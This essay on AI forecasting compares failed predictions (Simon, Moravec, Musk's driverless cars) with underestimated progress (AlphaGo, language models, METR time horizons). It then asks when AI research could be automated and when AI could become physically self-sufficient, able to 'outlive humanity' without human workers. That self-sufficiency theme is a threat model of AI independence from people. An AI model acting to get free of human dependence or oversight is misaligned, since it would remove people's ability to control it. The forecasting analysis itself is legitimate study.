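Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do, but by 1985 they could not. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast AGI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. He had estimated how many operations a human brain performs each second and extrapolated when computers would match that rate. According to AI Futures Project, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach in about 2000 and got dates in the late 2020s. Those forecasts have not been settled, though the 22.3% of researchers who told Cybernews that AGI exists might say that they have already come true.

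Forecasts about driverless cars have a worse record. In 2015 Elon Musk promised complete autonomy by 2017. In 2017 he said people would be able to sleep in their cars in about two years, and in 2019 he promised that by the following year there would be a million cars that needed no human attention. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's project, once hoped driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son would never need a driving licence. By 2019 he was saying they would take 30 to 50 years to spread. Brooks, who collected these statements, correctly predicted that Tesla would have no truly driverless taxis on ordinary streets at the end of 2020.

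He argued from this that AGI would take at least as long to build as a driverless car, because a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to drive. The argument is valid if "human-level" includes driving. However, language models have since become very good at programming and mathematics without learning to drive, so the argument is little help in predicting when an automated coder will arrive. It is still a fair argument about self-sufficient AI, which would need driverless trucks to reach its mines.

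Forecasters have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. One reader of Brooks's post recalled that in 2014 AI experts thought it would take at least ten more years for a program to beat the best Go players. AlphaGo did it in 2016. Cotra and Piper, in *AI-Generated Audio for Planned Obsolescence*, say that most experts were surprised by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress on benchmarks between 2022 and 2025, according to Futures of Intelligence (2026), and the Forecasting Research Institute says recent results suggest its median expert is still doing so.

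Greenblatt admits to a similar error. On software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, he had expected agents' time horizons to be about four times as long as METR's figures, but he now thinks they are about twenty times as long. Partly for this reason, he raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. In the same period, he found that agents' judgement was poor in many areas and improving much more slowly.

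Cotra's forecasts have moved earlier too. Her 2020 report, which estimated how much computing it would take to train something like a human brain, gave a median of 2050 for AGI. She now expects machines to be able to outlive humanity well before then. According to AI Prophecy Index, an anonymous ledger that uses AI to help score predictions, she forecast in January 2026 that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she had raised this to over 100 hours. METR's measurements are so uncertain at that length that it may be hard to tell whether she was right.

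The AI Impacts surveys show the same movement over a longer period. The median date for machines that can do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Eight years of that 27-year drop were the passage of time, and the other 19 came from researchers changing their minds. Forecasters who expect to revise in a particular direction should do so now, so repeated changes in one direction suggest that they have been reacting too slowly. But AI Impacts surveys a different group of people each time, and past revisions don't guarantee another. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts to later dates because progress was slower than they had expected, according to AI Prophecy Index, and in 2026 they moved them to earlier dates.

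The two kinds of forecasting error don't cancel out, because they mostly concern different tasks. The predictions that came true late were mostly about whole jobs or vehicles on real roads, while the advances that came sooner than expected were mostly in games, benchmarks and software. A program can pass a benchmark without a regulator's approval, a repair crew or a customer. Recent underestimates are therefore a good reason to expect an automated coder sooner than most experts predict, but a weaker reason to expect self-sufficient AI soon. They matter for self-sufficient AI mainly because better software might speed up everything else. The historical record is also biased, because people remember Simon's failed prediction better than the many cautious ones that nobody wrote down.

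### Forecasting without a trend

Forecasters predicting when AI will do a month's worth of programming can start from seven years of measurements, but they have no similar series for physical independence. For example, no one has measured what share of its output a chip factory could keep producing without its workers, or how that share has changed.

The growth in humanoid robots is the nearest substitute, but it started from almost nothing. Denain and Rivière point out that going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. They still regard the trend as some evidence, because humanoids are multiplying faster than many products did at the same stage and manufacturers have barely begun to invest in automated production lines.

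Most people who answer surveys about AI have no special knowledge that could fill this gap. AI Impacts chose its respondents because they had published research on machine learning, which doesn't teach them how often equipment fails in a power station. Lee said in the debate that he didn't know enough about the semiconductor industry to have a strong view. Knowledge of robotics doesn't settle the question either, because Cotra and Lee disagree partly about whether very intelligent software would make the history of robotics a poor guide. A survey of people who maintain chip factories, mines and power grids would be more informative about which jobs are hardest to automate, though they might know little about how fast AI is improving.

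Cotra's proposed count of the people whom AI systems still need would be a better basis for a forecast. If the number is now 30 million, in line with her guess, it would have to halve about fifteen times to reach 1,000. That means halving about every eight months to get there in ten years, or about every three years and four months to get there in Lee's fifty. A few years of counting could be enough to tell these rates apart, long before either date.

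Even this would not give a date for full independence, because the number could keep halving until it was close to zero without anyone knowing whether the last people could be replaced. If Lee is right about the final 1% of physical work, the number might fall quickly and then stop at several million. Cotra herself expects an ambiguous period in which robots are everywhere, people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain, and nobody can be sure whether the machines could manage without them.
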